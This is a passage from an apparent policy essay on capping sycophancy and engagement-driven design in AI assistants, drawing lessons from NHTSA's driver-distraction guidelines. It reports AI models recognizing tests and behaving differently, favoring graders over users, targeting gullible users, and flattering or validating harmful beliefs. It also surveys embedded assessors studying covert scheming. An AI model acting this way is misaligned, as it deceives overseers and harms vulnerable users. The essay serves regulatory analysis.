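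Since the test costs little to run, a company could also repeat it until its assistant passed. An assistant that fails in 5 percent of conversations has only a 4.8 percent chance of getting through 59 without a failure, but a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. The regulator should therefore count every attempt, or run the test itself with scripts the company hasn't seen. New scripts would also make it harder to train a model on the answers, though the model might still detect that it was being tested.

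## How a product that passed can stop complying

A pass shows how a product behaved during a test. Afterward, the company still wants people to use the product more, and it can change the product at any time. An assistant can therefore exceed the limit again, or stay under it while doing as much harm as before, even if nobody at the company means to break the rule. Checks exist for both problems, but most need data only the company has. Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors more access in late 2026, though apparently not to study engagement or sycophancy.

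### What a company does under a cap

A company that optimizes for engagement picks the version of its product that people use most. Under a limit, it picks the version that people use most among those that pass:

maximize E(x) subject to M(x) ≤ c

Here x is all the company's choices about the product, E is engagement, M is the measured quantity (such as the rate of unwarranted agreement), and c is the cap. The rule limits the company's choices but doesn't change its goal.

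In an invented example, a company can raise engagement by making its assistant more agreeable or by ending more replies with hooks. It has 25 points of effort to divide between the two. Each point raises the rate of unwarranted agreement, a, or the rate of hooks, h, by one percentage point. Each extra point helps less than the one before, so the gain in engagement is 4√a + 3√h. The table shows the company's best choice with and without a 4 percent cap on unwarranted agreement:

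| | No cap | 4% cap on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted agreement | 16% | 4% |
| Replies with hooks | 9% | 21% |
| Gain in engagement | 25 | 21.7 |

The cap cuts unwarranted agreement by three-quarters but reduces the company's gain by only 13 percent, because the company shifts its effort to hooks. Total harm falls by 29 percent if a point of hooks does half as much harm as a point of unwarranted agreement, and rises by 35 percent if it does twice as much.

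The company could also put the effort freed by the cap into something that helps users. If making the assistant faster raised engagement as much as hooks do, half of that effort would go into speed. So a cap on one tactic encourages both honest competition and every tactic the regulator doesn't measure.

The more options a company has, the less engagement it loses by complying with a limit. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020), a mathematical study of audits, found that a platform can pass without losing any engagement under some conditions, roughly when it has enough freedom in what it shows. But a regulator shouldn't take easy compliance as a sign that the harm has gone.

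*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a system pursues a goal that leaves out some of what people care about. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation service care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content variety and the community's wellbeing, but tell the system to maximize only the first two. The four compete for limited attention and screen space, so the paper caps the sum of their squares at 100.

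If none of the four scores can fall below zero, the best mix is 5 on each, for a total of 20. The system instead raises the two measured scores to about 7.1 each and lets the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that whenever this kind of optimization converges, everything left out of the goal ends up at its minimum.

A real company stops well short of that point, partly because users leave. Still, the result is a reason to measure several things and to expect problems in whatever remains unmeasured. Even measuring everything may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds that a system can produce terrible results even if its objective includes everything people care about.

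Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to change the goal at regular intervals in response to what has happened. A regulator could similarly review its measurements every year and add any hooks that companies have started relying on.

### The same flattery in different words

A company can also lower its score without changing its behavior much. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyzes this problem for platforms that recommend posts. A regulator's software scores each post's harm from 0 to 1, and the average score of everything shown has to stay under a limit. But two versions of a post can mean the same thing and get different scores.

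In Burnat and Davidson's invented catalog, one reworded harmful post scores only 0.10. If the limit is 0.20, a platform could show nothing but that post and pass. They fix this by grouping posts that mean the same thing and giving each post the highest score in its group. Every harmful group then scores at least 0.85, so harmful posts can make up at most 0.20 / 0.85, or about 24 percent, of what the platform shows.

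Assistants have the same weakness. "Your brother is being unfair" and "anyone would feel let down by a brother like that" could have the same effect on the tenant from the earlier example, but a grader looking for explicit verdicts would flag only the first. If a company trains its assistant against the grader, the flattery that remains will be the kind the grader misses, even if nobody planned it.

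The repair is harder to apply to assistants because it depends on a fixed, published list of versions, and an assistant can always write a new one. A regulator could still adopt the principle by grading what a reply leads the user to believe and adding newly discovered wordings to the grader's instructions.

The most useful check here is for the company to disclose the metrics it uses to choose between versions, along with the results. The regulator can then see what the company is optimizing and decide where to look next. If the company picks versions by return visits, the regulator should look for invitations to come back, whereas flattery is the more likely problem if it picks them by thumbs-up ratings.

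Georgetown Law has drawn up similar questions. It asks whether companies have run A/B tests of sycophantic behavior to see the effect on growth or paid subscriptions, who authorizes each release, and whether executives' pay depends on figures such as daily messages per user. Companies would probably object that the answers are trade secrets, so a rule could require disclosure only to the regulator.

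### Updates and live experiments

NHTSA's test suited a product that stayed the same for years. Carmakers traditionally changed a dashboard when they redesigned the car, although many cars now get software updates. An AI assistant can change overnight, and ChatGPT users went through three versions in about five days around the April 2025 update.

Users can also have different versions at the same time. If a company runs ten independent A/B tests with two options each, the product has 1,024 possible versions, and an inspector who opens one account sees only one.

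Testing the model alone doesn't solve this, because the software around it matters too. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, made this point about AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The point applies equally to an assistant's system prompt and memory.

The natural check is to retest the product after certain changes, which the rule would have to define. These could include a new or retrained model, a new reward signal, a revised system prompt, a change to memory, and any experiment the company wants to extend to all users. Cosmetic changes, such as a new menu color, wouldn't require a retest.

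A full test before every change would delay urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's change to the system prompt after that update. A company could release a repair immediately and test it within a few days.

Frequent testing also makes a good product more likely to fail at least once by chance. An assistant with a 93 percent chance of passing any one test has only a 23 percent chance of passing 20 in a row. A regulator could use a short screening test for small changes and require the full test only when the screening result looks bad.

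### Two users with different products

An assistant with memory can treat two people differently even when they use the same version. The tenant's assistant may remember months of complaints about his brother, while an inspector's new account has no history. Evidence that a short user profile increases inappropriate agreement suggests this difference matters, but a profile contains much less than a year of conversations. Georgetown Law lists the effect of accumulated memory on harmful replies as an open question, and also asks whether companies have measured how longer memory affects user retention.

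*Engagement Maximization* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for concern as well. It models a platform that knows its user's preferences perfectly and can show any information it likes. When the platform maximizes the user's attention, the user spends a lot of time on it but ends up no better off than without it. No real company knows its users that well, but giving an assistant memory brings a company closer. In an example where the platform can send only a more limited set of signals, the user gains something. This suggests that a limit can help users even if the company keeps maximizing engagement.

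Testers can check for this by running the same test on accounts with long histories. If an assistant sides with mistaken users in 5 percent of conversations on new accounts and 12 percent on old ones, and 70 percent of conversations take place on old accounts, the overall rate is 9.9 percent. A test that used only new accounts would find about half that rate.

A tester could generate the histories with scripts or ask people to donate their own. Scripted histories are easy to produce but may not resemble real use. Either way, the company would have to let the tester load a history into an account, because otherwise a one-year history would take a year to create.

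An average over many histories could hide serious harm to a few people. In the experiment where a model learned to target gullible users, only 2 percent of users were affected. A random sample of 100 histories has a 13 percent chance of including none from those users. The tester should therefore deliberately include histories of people who seem isolated or dependent, and report their results separately.

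### When a model recognizes a test

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize that someone is testing them. Apollo Research, an organization that tests whether AI models work against their developers' intentions, has studied this with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in this joint work, models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behavior, and that models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning progresses.

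*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing only the finished model isn't enough, partly because the model may recognize the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to do well on those tests.

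This research is about models that might resist human control, so it doesn't show how inaccurate a sycophancy test would be. But an assistant might still correct a simulated user who is obviously there to be corrected, then give in to a real user.

Samples of real conversations would show whether an assistant's test results match its behavior in use. If it sided with mistaken users in 4 percent of test conversations and 9 percent of real ones, the regulator would know not to rely on the test. It wouldn't know the cause of the difference, which could partly be that real users bring harder cases.

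Privacy is the main obstacle to outside audits. Belli (2026) observes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that outsiders can study what a social media algorithm shows, at least for public profiles, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Auditors may have to ask users to donate conversations, which is slow and may not produce a typical sample. Users will probably share a conversation about a recipe more readily than one about whether to leave their husband.

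A regulator could instead give the company grading software to run on its own servers and receive only the totals. OpenAI's study with the MIT Media Lab used software to search millions of conversations for emotional cues. The regulator would still need someone inside the company to confirm that the sample was random and that the software ran unaltered.

### What outside assessors can see

Some assessors now work inside the company they assess. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six team members have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in predefined categories, and that Anthropic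 decides what falls into them.

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR's access doesn't include customer data. This exclusion protects users' privacy, but it probably prevents METR from seeing the samples of real conversations that would show whether a test for flattery can be trusted.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Besides METR and Apollo Research, they are Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The subjects in the table come from the organizations' own announcements and from the passages of OpenAI's statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

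| Company | Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | The company's risk levels, incidents and safeguards |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly the systems that monitor models |
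| OpenAI | Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) |

None of these subjects is engagement or sycophancy. The choice is defensible, since qualified assessors are scarce and a model that escapes human control could do far more damage than one that flatters people. Transluce's subject comes closest, because flattery can be a form of manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December 2026, with access to selected internal tests and many transcripts from training and evaluation. But it doesn't mention the A/B tests OpenAI relied on when it released the flattering update.

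The assessors at OpenAI also have less access than the company had led people to expect. In September 2026, Altman promised "employee-like access," but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

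Staff reportedly discussed the model's sycophancy on Slack before the April 2025 update. An assessor without Slack access, who saw only the test results, would have missed that discussion.

Access to employees also helps less if the assessor can't use what they say. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research can publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

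Even when assessors have deep access, the public may see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to say that evidence had been redacted. A/B test results are also commercially sensitive, so an assessment of engagement could easily face the same problem.

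### Access that companies can withdraw

These arrangements are voluntary, and social media companies have ended voluntary access before. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, recalls that platforms were then starting to open internal data to outside researchers. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. In 2023 Twitter ended free data access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram.

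METR's team at Anthropic works under an enforceable contract, which many academics studying social media never had, but a contract can expire and the company can decline to renew it. Apollo Research's pilot lasts four months. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their own pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. During the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

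A company has the most reason to end an assessor's access when the findings are about to hurt it. If the assessor reported that a popular new version flattered users twice as often as the old one, the company could fix the version or let the access agreement lapse. Under competitive pressure, letting the agreement lapse might look like the better option.

Legislation can remove that option. Belli points to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a legal right to public and private platform data for studying systemic risks. Belli adds that the main AI laws, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, still depend mostly on companies assessing themselves. Anthropic argues that all leading AI companies should admit outside evaluators, and aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support them. A data-access law would be useful for a limit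 on flattery only if it covered A/B test results and samples of conversations, which none of the current arrangements clearly includes.

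## Who checks, who complies and where users go instead

NHTSA's limits on screens are voluntary. The agency expected carmakers to follow them and promised to test cars on sale. It also planned guidelines for phones and voice control but has not issued them. In 2021 the industry dropped its own time limits for cars that monitor their drivers. A limit on assistants would need firmer enforcement. It would also have to avoid pushing vulnerable users to worse products, because a few heavy users switching could cancel out its benefits.

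### Why NHTSA didn't write a regulation

NHTSA gave four reasons for choosing guidelines over a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard, which carmakers would have had to meet. Distraction needed more research, car electronics were changing quickly, and there was too little data to estimate what a regulation would cost or achieve. Drivers also differ so much that it is hard to design an objective, repeatable test, as NHTSA confirmed in its own trials with groups of 24.

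The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted a regulation. It argued that technology is always changing and that distraction is the same problem whichever device causes it. It also pointed out that police named a built-in device in 26,000 crashes in 2010, or one every 20 minutes. It suggested, as one option, prohibiting new devices unless research clearly showed that they didn't impair driving.

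NHTSA conceded that its reasons for choosing guidelines didn't necessarily rule out a regulation. It relied on a prediction that many carmakers would follow the guidelines voluntarily, because they had sent detailed comments and come to its meetings. This was weak evidence, since companies also send detailed comments on rules they hope to weaken.

Because NHTSA issued guidelines instead of a standard, carmakers don't have to certify that their cars comply, as they must with federal standards. NHTSA can order a recall if a car violates a standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, but failing to follow the guidelines doesn't by itself prove a defect. Following them doesn't rule out a recall either. If a screen malfunctioned and interfered with the car's safety systems often enough, NHTSA could order a recall even if the screen had passed every glance test.

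NHTSA's argument about fast change is stronger for assistants than for cars, because a company can replace a model overnight, but a tester can run hundreds of conversations cheaply, which weakens the argument about testing.

### What carmakers and Consumers Union wanted

NHTSA had expected carmakers to need only minor changes. Toyota replied that most of its devices would not meet the proposed guidelines. Chrysler ran the tests with participants and concluded that most of its systems would probably need costly changes. NHTSA answered that the guidelines were voluntary, so nobody had to spend anything, and that carmakers could make the changes when they next redesigned a model. But if most devices failed and nobody had to fix them, there was less reason to expect carmakers to comply.

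They also disagreed about timing. Chrysler thought it could take a decade for all its models to conform. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, said many of the changes involved only software, which carmakers could update even in cars they had already sold. NHTSA extended its estimate from two years to three, so that redesigned models could conform from model year 2017. It set no date for models that carmakers didn't redesign.

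General Motors wanted to keep its own test. It tested people aged 45 to 65, whose results were generally worse, and sometimes used fewer than 24 of them but required a larger share to pass. It kept the industry's 20-second limit. NHTSA replied that carmakers could use any test they liked, but that its own checks would strictly follow the published procedure. The same arrangement would suit AI assistants, with companies using whatever tests helped them during development and the regulator judging the finished product with a fixed test.

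Chrysler opposed any monitoring, saying it had followed the industry's guidelines for more than a decade without being monitored. It also worried that spot checks would lead to subjective conclusions, and asked that any published results cover every make and model so that no carmaker gained an advantage. Young suggested publishing the results alongside NHTSA's other safety ratings. NHTSA said it would test production cars from a large portion of the makes and models on sale and consider publishing the results.

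### What became of the promises

NHTSA updated its test procedures in 2019 but doesn't appear to have published results showing which cars pass. Without those results, nobody can say whether its prediction about carmakers was right.

The guidelines for phones stalled as a draft. Besides Driver Mode, NHTSA (2016) proposed letting drivers pair a phone with the car and use it through the car's own screen, where the 2013 limits would apply. The agency accepted comments until February 2017, but the 2013 guidelines were still the only final ones when a fatal crash in Wisconsin drew attention to the lack of final guidelines for phones.

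On May 12, 2023, a 17-year-old who was texting reacted too late to a school bus stopping ahead. His pickup hit the bus and killed a 13-year-old waiting to board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Vehicle Collision with Stopped School Bus and Student Pedestrian*, calls the 2013 guidelines "lacking." They do not account for 12 years of new technology and cover only what drivers do by looking at and touching built-in devices. The board asked NHTSA for new guidelines that would also cover phones and aftermarket devices. NTSB's *Safety Alert to U.S. Drivers* announced the request in July 2025.

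In March 2026, NHTSA responded to the wider problem by proposing a study of Apple CarPlay and Android Auto, which show a phone's apps on the car's screen, in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction* (2026). Up to 56 people would do six to nine tasks on these systems and the carmakers' own while wearing the glasses that block their view at intervals. Another 72 would do some of the same tasks while driving on a closed track in Utah. The researchers would check which tasks meet the 2013 guidelines and use the findings to inform future ones.

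This research is useful, but it isn't the monitoring NHTSA promised. The first part would cover at most three vehicles. The planned voice guidelines also seem to be at the research stage, since Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Proposed Research Study* mentions a separate proposal to study voice commands.

Consumer Reports, formerly Consumers Union, thinks the phone study is too narrow. It would rather know which aspects of a screen distract drivers, where the system fails them, and how they adapt. A sycophancy test has the same limitation. A failure rate of 12 percent shows that an assistant has a problem, but its developers still have to find out whether the cause is the training data, the system prompt or the assistant's memory.

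### Tests and ratings by outsiders

Independent testers can publish results even if the regulator doesn't. In 2017, researchers at the University of Utah tested the infotainment systems of 30 new cars for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. They scored each system on how much it occupied drivers' eyes and minds and how long the tasks took. They rated demand as high or very high for 23 of the systems and low for none.

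Entering a destination took 40 seconds on average. That includes time spent looking at the road, so it isn't directly comparable with the 12-second limit. But a task that only just passes the test with the glasses takes about 24 seconds, because the lenses are opaque half the time. Many of these systems would therefore probably have failed if they had let drivers enter a destination while driving.

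Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, can put more pressure on carmakers because they advertise its stars. Its 2026 ratings give points for physical controls for basic functions such as indicators and wipers. A carmaker can still put everything on a touchscreen, but it loses those points. Checking for physical controls is simple, much like checking whether an AI assistant has a button that ends a conversation.

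Ratings could work for assistants too, since tests such as FIGS and DarkBench already compare models. But car buyers want a safe car, whereas many users prefer a flattering assistant and may not notice the flattery. A rating would probably influence schools, employers and parents more than people choosing for themselves. It would have to name the version tested and expire when the company changed that version.

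### The industry's exemption for cars that monitor drivers

In December 2021, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which now maintains the industry's guidelines, exempted some cars from the Driver Focus-Telematics Working Group's limits on glances and task length. A car is exempt if it measures the driver's awareness of the road and adjusts access to the screen accordingly. It can measure awareness directly, by tracking the driver's eyes, or indirectly, for example by counting how often the driver uses the screen. It may also take into account traffic or whether it has collision-avoidance features.

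There is a good case for adaptive limits, because a fixed limit is the same on a crowded city street as on a deserted highway, no matter how much the driver has already been looking away. The National Academies study found that the timing of a glance matters a great deal. A car that tracks its driver could also detect ten short tasks in a row, each within the 12-second limit. The industry says more flexible screens would reduce the "lure" of an unrestricted phone. Consumer Reports also wants research on adaptive limits, partly because drivers often split tasks into smaller steps to suit the traffic.

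The exemption is risky because it sets so few requirements. The amendment doesn't specify how accurately a car must measure awareness, how much access it must remove, or when. It mentions only that the industry may consider separate guidelines later. A carmaker could count taps on the screen, block one menu after 50 taps in a minute, and argue that the limits on glances no longer applied to the car. A driver could then look away for 30 seconds to enter an address with only 25 taps, too few to trigger the block.

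Before the 2013 guidelines, BMW argued that carmakers could update their own rules more easily than a federal agency could. The amendment suggests BMW was right about speed. But NHTSA had replied that safety groups, other agencies and the public should also have a say, and another commenter, Paul Green, noted that the public couldn't attend the meetings where the industry wrote its original guidelines. A quick process is less attractive if the companies that have to follow a limit can also remove it.

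A safer version would keep the fixed limit until a carmaker had shown that its adaptive system worked at least as well. Testers could have one group drive with the adaptive system and another with the fixed limit, then compare when and for how long each group looked away from the road.

### An assistant that claims to detect distress

An AI company could ask for a similar exemption, arguing that a fixed cap on flattery is unnecessary because its assistant detects when a user is in distress and becomes more careful. This is plausible, since a person in crisis needs a different reply from someone choosing a sofa.

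Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day, and the user is in distress in 1 percent of them. If the detector catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it would flag 57,500 conversations, only 8,000 of which involve distress, and miss another 2,000 that do. If the company no longer had to meet the cap, the assistant could flatter the users in those 2,000 conversations without limit.

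Even a perfect distress detector would miss much of the harm. The woman with the candle shop is excited about her plan, not distressed, and that is when flattery could harm her most. The tenant complaining about his brother may be calm. A detector would also have to recognize bad judgment and serious stakes, which is much harder than recognizing distress.

Measurements in cars are also easier to check. A camera can track where a driver is looking, and a tester can compare its readings with video. Nobody can observe distress directly, so measurements of it depend heavily on how the company defines it. Georgetown Law (2025) raises this problem about figures OpenAI published on users who showed signs of psychosis or self-harm. OpenAI didn't explain why it chose those categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, or describe its method in detail. It also warned that later measurements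 might not be comparable with earlier ones.

A regulator should therefore let a detector tighten the limit but not loosen it. An assistant's unwarranted agreement might be capped at 10 percent in all conversations and 2 percent in those the detector flags. The company would gain nothing from a detector that missed people, provided that outside testers chose the conversations for the stricter cap and included any the detector missed.

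### Whether drivers turned to their phones

Carmakers warned that strict limits on built-in screens could make driving more dangerous. The Alliance argued that drivers would quickly switch to phones, and Toyota pointed out that phones aren't designed for use while driving.

NHTSA disagreed. It expected drivers to pair their phones with their cars because the car offered easier controls and clearer sound, and it saw no evidence that they would then disconnect the phone just to use a function the car had locked out. Someone who could dictate a message would have little reason to pick up the phone and type it. The prediction was reasonable, but NHTSA had no trial to support it, and it depended on voice controls that the guidelines didn't cover.

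Crash figures don't settle the question. In 2014, phones were involved in about 68,000 police-reported nonfatal crashes and in fatal crashes that killed 404 people, according to NHTSA. In 2023, they were involved in 64,979 crashes that killed 397 people, according to NTSB. These figures show no surge after the guidelines, but police often miss phone use, and state laws and phones themselves changed over the same period. Nobody knows what the figures would have been without the guidelines, or how many cars followed them.

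The Wisconsin crash isn't evidence of a switch either, because the pickup was a 2010 model and its screen couldn't have been designed to follow the 2013 guidelines. But the crash does show the danger of leaving phones out of the rules. The NTSB has asked eight phone makers to install a lockout that turns on by default in a moving vehicle and still allows emergency use. It rates seven of the companies' responses as unacceptable, including those of Google and Samsung, but doesn't list Apple's among them. The companies can ignore the board because it can only make recommendations.

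A driver may also choose the phone because it works better. In 2018, the University of Utah researchers compared CarPlay and Android Auto with the built-in systems of five cars and found that the phone-based systems were generally quicker and less demanding. Improving the permitted option may therefore reduce distraction more than tightening its limits would.

### Where an assistant's users could go

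People who find a regulated assistant too frank could move to a companion app or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own equipment. How much this matters depends on how bad the alternative is and who moves.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an assistant sides with mistaken users in 10 percent of conversations, and a cap reduces this to 4 percent. An unregulated app does so in 25 percent. If a share s of the conversations moves to the app, the overall rate is:

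4 × (1 − s) + 25 × s

This equals the original 10 percent when s is about 0.29, so the cap helps overall unless more than about 29 percent of the conversations move.

But people don't use assistants equally. If 5 percent of users account for half of these conversations and all of them leave, the overall rate rises to 14.5 percent. The cap would then have made things worse, even though the 95 percent of users who stayed got better advice. A regulator should therefore find out who leaves as well as how many. This concern is realistic because emotional conversations were spread very unevenly among users in OpenAI's study with the MIT Media Lab.

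There is little direct evidence that users move to other apps. The 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users who still used GPT-4o daily before its retirement probably numbered several hundred thousand, and some were deeply attached to it. Their protests show that they wanted to keep a warmer model, but don't show whether they switched to a companion app after losing it.

Users who do move from general assistants to companion apps could end up with a worse product, since five of the six companion apps in the farewell study used manipulative goodbyes. The sixth didn't, which shows that companion apps can work without them. A limit that covered both kinds of product would remove much of the concern about users moving between them.

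NHTSA's guidelines for cars limited built-in screens but left out phones, the likely alternative for drivers. State chatbot laws in Washington, Oregon and California instead began by concentrating on companion chatbots, which users might turn to if general assistants became stricter. This would make switching less harmful, although many of the strongest provisions protect only minors.

Open-weight models are harder to cover. A regulator can test an app built on one, because a company operates the app, but it can't realistically test every copy running on someone's own computer. Making the original model less sycophantic wouldn't solve the problem either. Instructions alone greatly reduced sycophancy in FIGS, so opposite instructions could probably make many models more flattering.

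Running a model at home takes some effort, however, and a person who tells it to agree with everything knows to expect agreement. This is closer to asking a loyal friend for support than to trusting an adviser who seems impartial. A limit on commercial products could reasonably exempt this use, at least for adults.

NHTSA responded to substitution by keeping the safer product attractive, and this should work for assistants too. An assistant that is accurate and warm, as GPT-6 Astra was in its best FIGS result, would give people less reason to leave than one that avoided flattery by being cold. The second limit, on coldness and needless disagreement, would therefore help keep people using the regulated product.

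### Ways to enforce a limit on assistants

A limit could rely on several kinds of enforcement, which differ mainly in who checks and what a company stands to lose:

| Method | Who checks | What a failure can lead to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | A delayed or withdrawn version | The company can waive it |
| Published ratings | Independent testers | Lost customers and bad publicity | Many users like flattery |
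| State chatbot law | State officials, or users who sue | Penalties or damages | Coverage varies by state and age |
| Consumer-protection action | State or federal officials | Court orders, penalties or a settlement | Officials must show unfairness or deception |
| Liability suit | A court | Damages or a settlement | It comes after the harm |

Company policy is the quickest way to limit engaging features, as OpenAI's rollback of its flattering update showed. But Georgetown Law argues that occasional blog posts with figures the company has selected aren't enough. It proposes independent audits that government agencies conduct or can at least review, a public log of incidents and corrections, and protected channels for staff to report concerns.

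It also proposes recalls, which are easier for an assistant than for a car because the company can restore an earlier version for everyone without a dealer visit. But the earlier version may be flattering too, as OpenAI's was in April 2025, and a rollback doesn't correct advice that people have already received. Georgetown Law therefore proposes that companies notify users who got harmful sycophantic replies and give them specific examples. If the candle shop owner learned on Thursday that her assistant had been flattering people all week, she could reconsider before giving notice on Friday.

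State chatbot laws already provide penalties, and some let users sue. They mostly regulate reminders, manipulative tactics and crisis procedures. None of the laws covered here limits how often an assistant can agree with users without good reason, so a company could comply and still offer a very sycophantic assistant.

**Consumer-protection law** can apply to chatbots without a new statute. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm and made money from engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The attorneys general of 44 states also wrote to AI executives about harm to children and teenagers, and those of California and Delaware followed up with OpenAI's board, according to Georgetown Law.

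This route works best when a company has made a promise that officials can check. Officials would struggle to prove that an assistant is unfairly agreeable in general. They would have a much simpler deception case if its maker advertised that it sided with mistaken users in less than 5 percent of test conversations, and the company's own records showed 20 percent. A voluntary limit could become partly enforceable once a company publicly claimed to meet it.

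**Liability suits** can reach harms that no regulator foresaw. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the product was too engaging to be safe.

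Sycophancy is more central to the suit that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI designed it to foster dependence. The insurer's lawsuit over Graciela Dela Torre's disability claim also involves sycophancy, but the alleged harm is financial.

In such cases, someone has to show that the assistant contributed to the harm, which is difficult when a person had other troubles or other advisers. A published limit could make this easier. If an assistant had failed a recognized test before its release, a court could treat that as evidence that its maker knew about the problem. The failed test shouldn't be conclusive, because the company might have fixed the fault, or the fault might have had nothing to do with the injury. Similarly, failing to follow NHTSA's guidelines doesn't by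 itself prove that a car is defective.

Lawsuits can also uncover internal documents, such as A/B test results, that outside assessors may not see. But a settlement can keep those documents private, and injured users have to be willing to spend years in court. Lawsuits are therefore useful alongside testing before release, but a poor substitute for it.

### Whether differing state rules protect anyone

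Ambrose warns that the nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could produce a patchwork of rules that makes compliance harder without meaningfully protecting children. Ambrose opposes regulating time limits and "scapegoating" sycophancy, and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. One proposal is for Congress to require a setting on phones and computers that lets parents mark a child's account. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark, so they wouldn't need to collect identity documents from everyone.

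Differing state laws do burden companies, but the number of bills overstates the burden because many never become law. The burden also depends on whether the rules conflict. If one state requires a break reminder every three hours and another every two, a company can remind everyone every two hours. Differences in definitions are harder to handle. If a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot in one state but not in another, its maker needs lawyers to decide which features to change and where, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

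Either a uniform federal law or a single state's law could succeed or fail at protecting children. Ambrose's doubts about time limits have some support, since the evidence that time spent is itself harmful is weak. The doubts about regulating sycophancy are less convincing, because randomized experiments have shown that sycophancy affects people's judgment. Those experiments tested adults, so they don't show how large the effect is in children.

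Marking an account as a child's would help an assistant recognize a child but wouldn't make its advice more honest. Parental controls are similarly limited, because a parent can turn off notifications or set a time limit but can't easily tell whether an assistant has been agreeing too readily with a 15-year-old about a fight with a friend.

States could reduce the burden on companies by accepting the same test while keeping their own laws. One laboratory could measure how often an assistant agrees without good reason or disagrees needlessly, and each state could set its own caps on those rates. A company would then need one set of results instead of 50. A shared body could also publish answers to questions about unclear cases, as NHTSA planned to do by posting letters interpreting its guidelines. If one company asked whether a warning about a bug counts as discouraging a user from leaving,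 every other company could read the answer.
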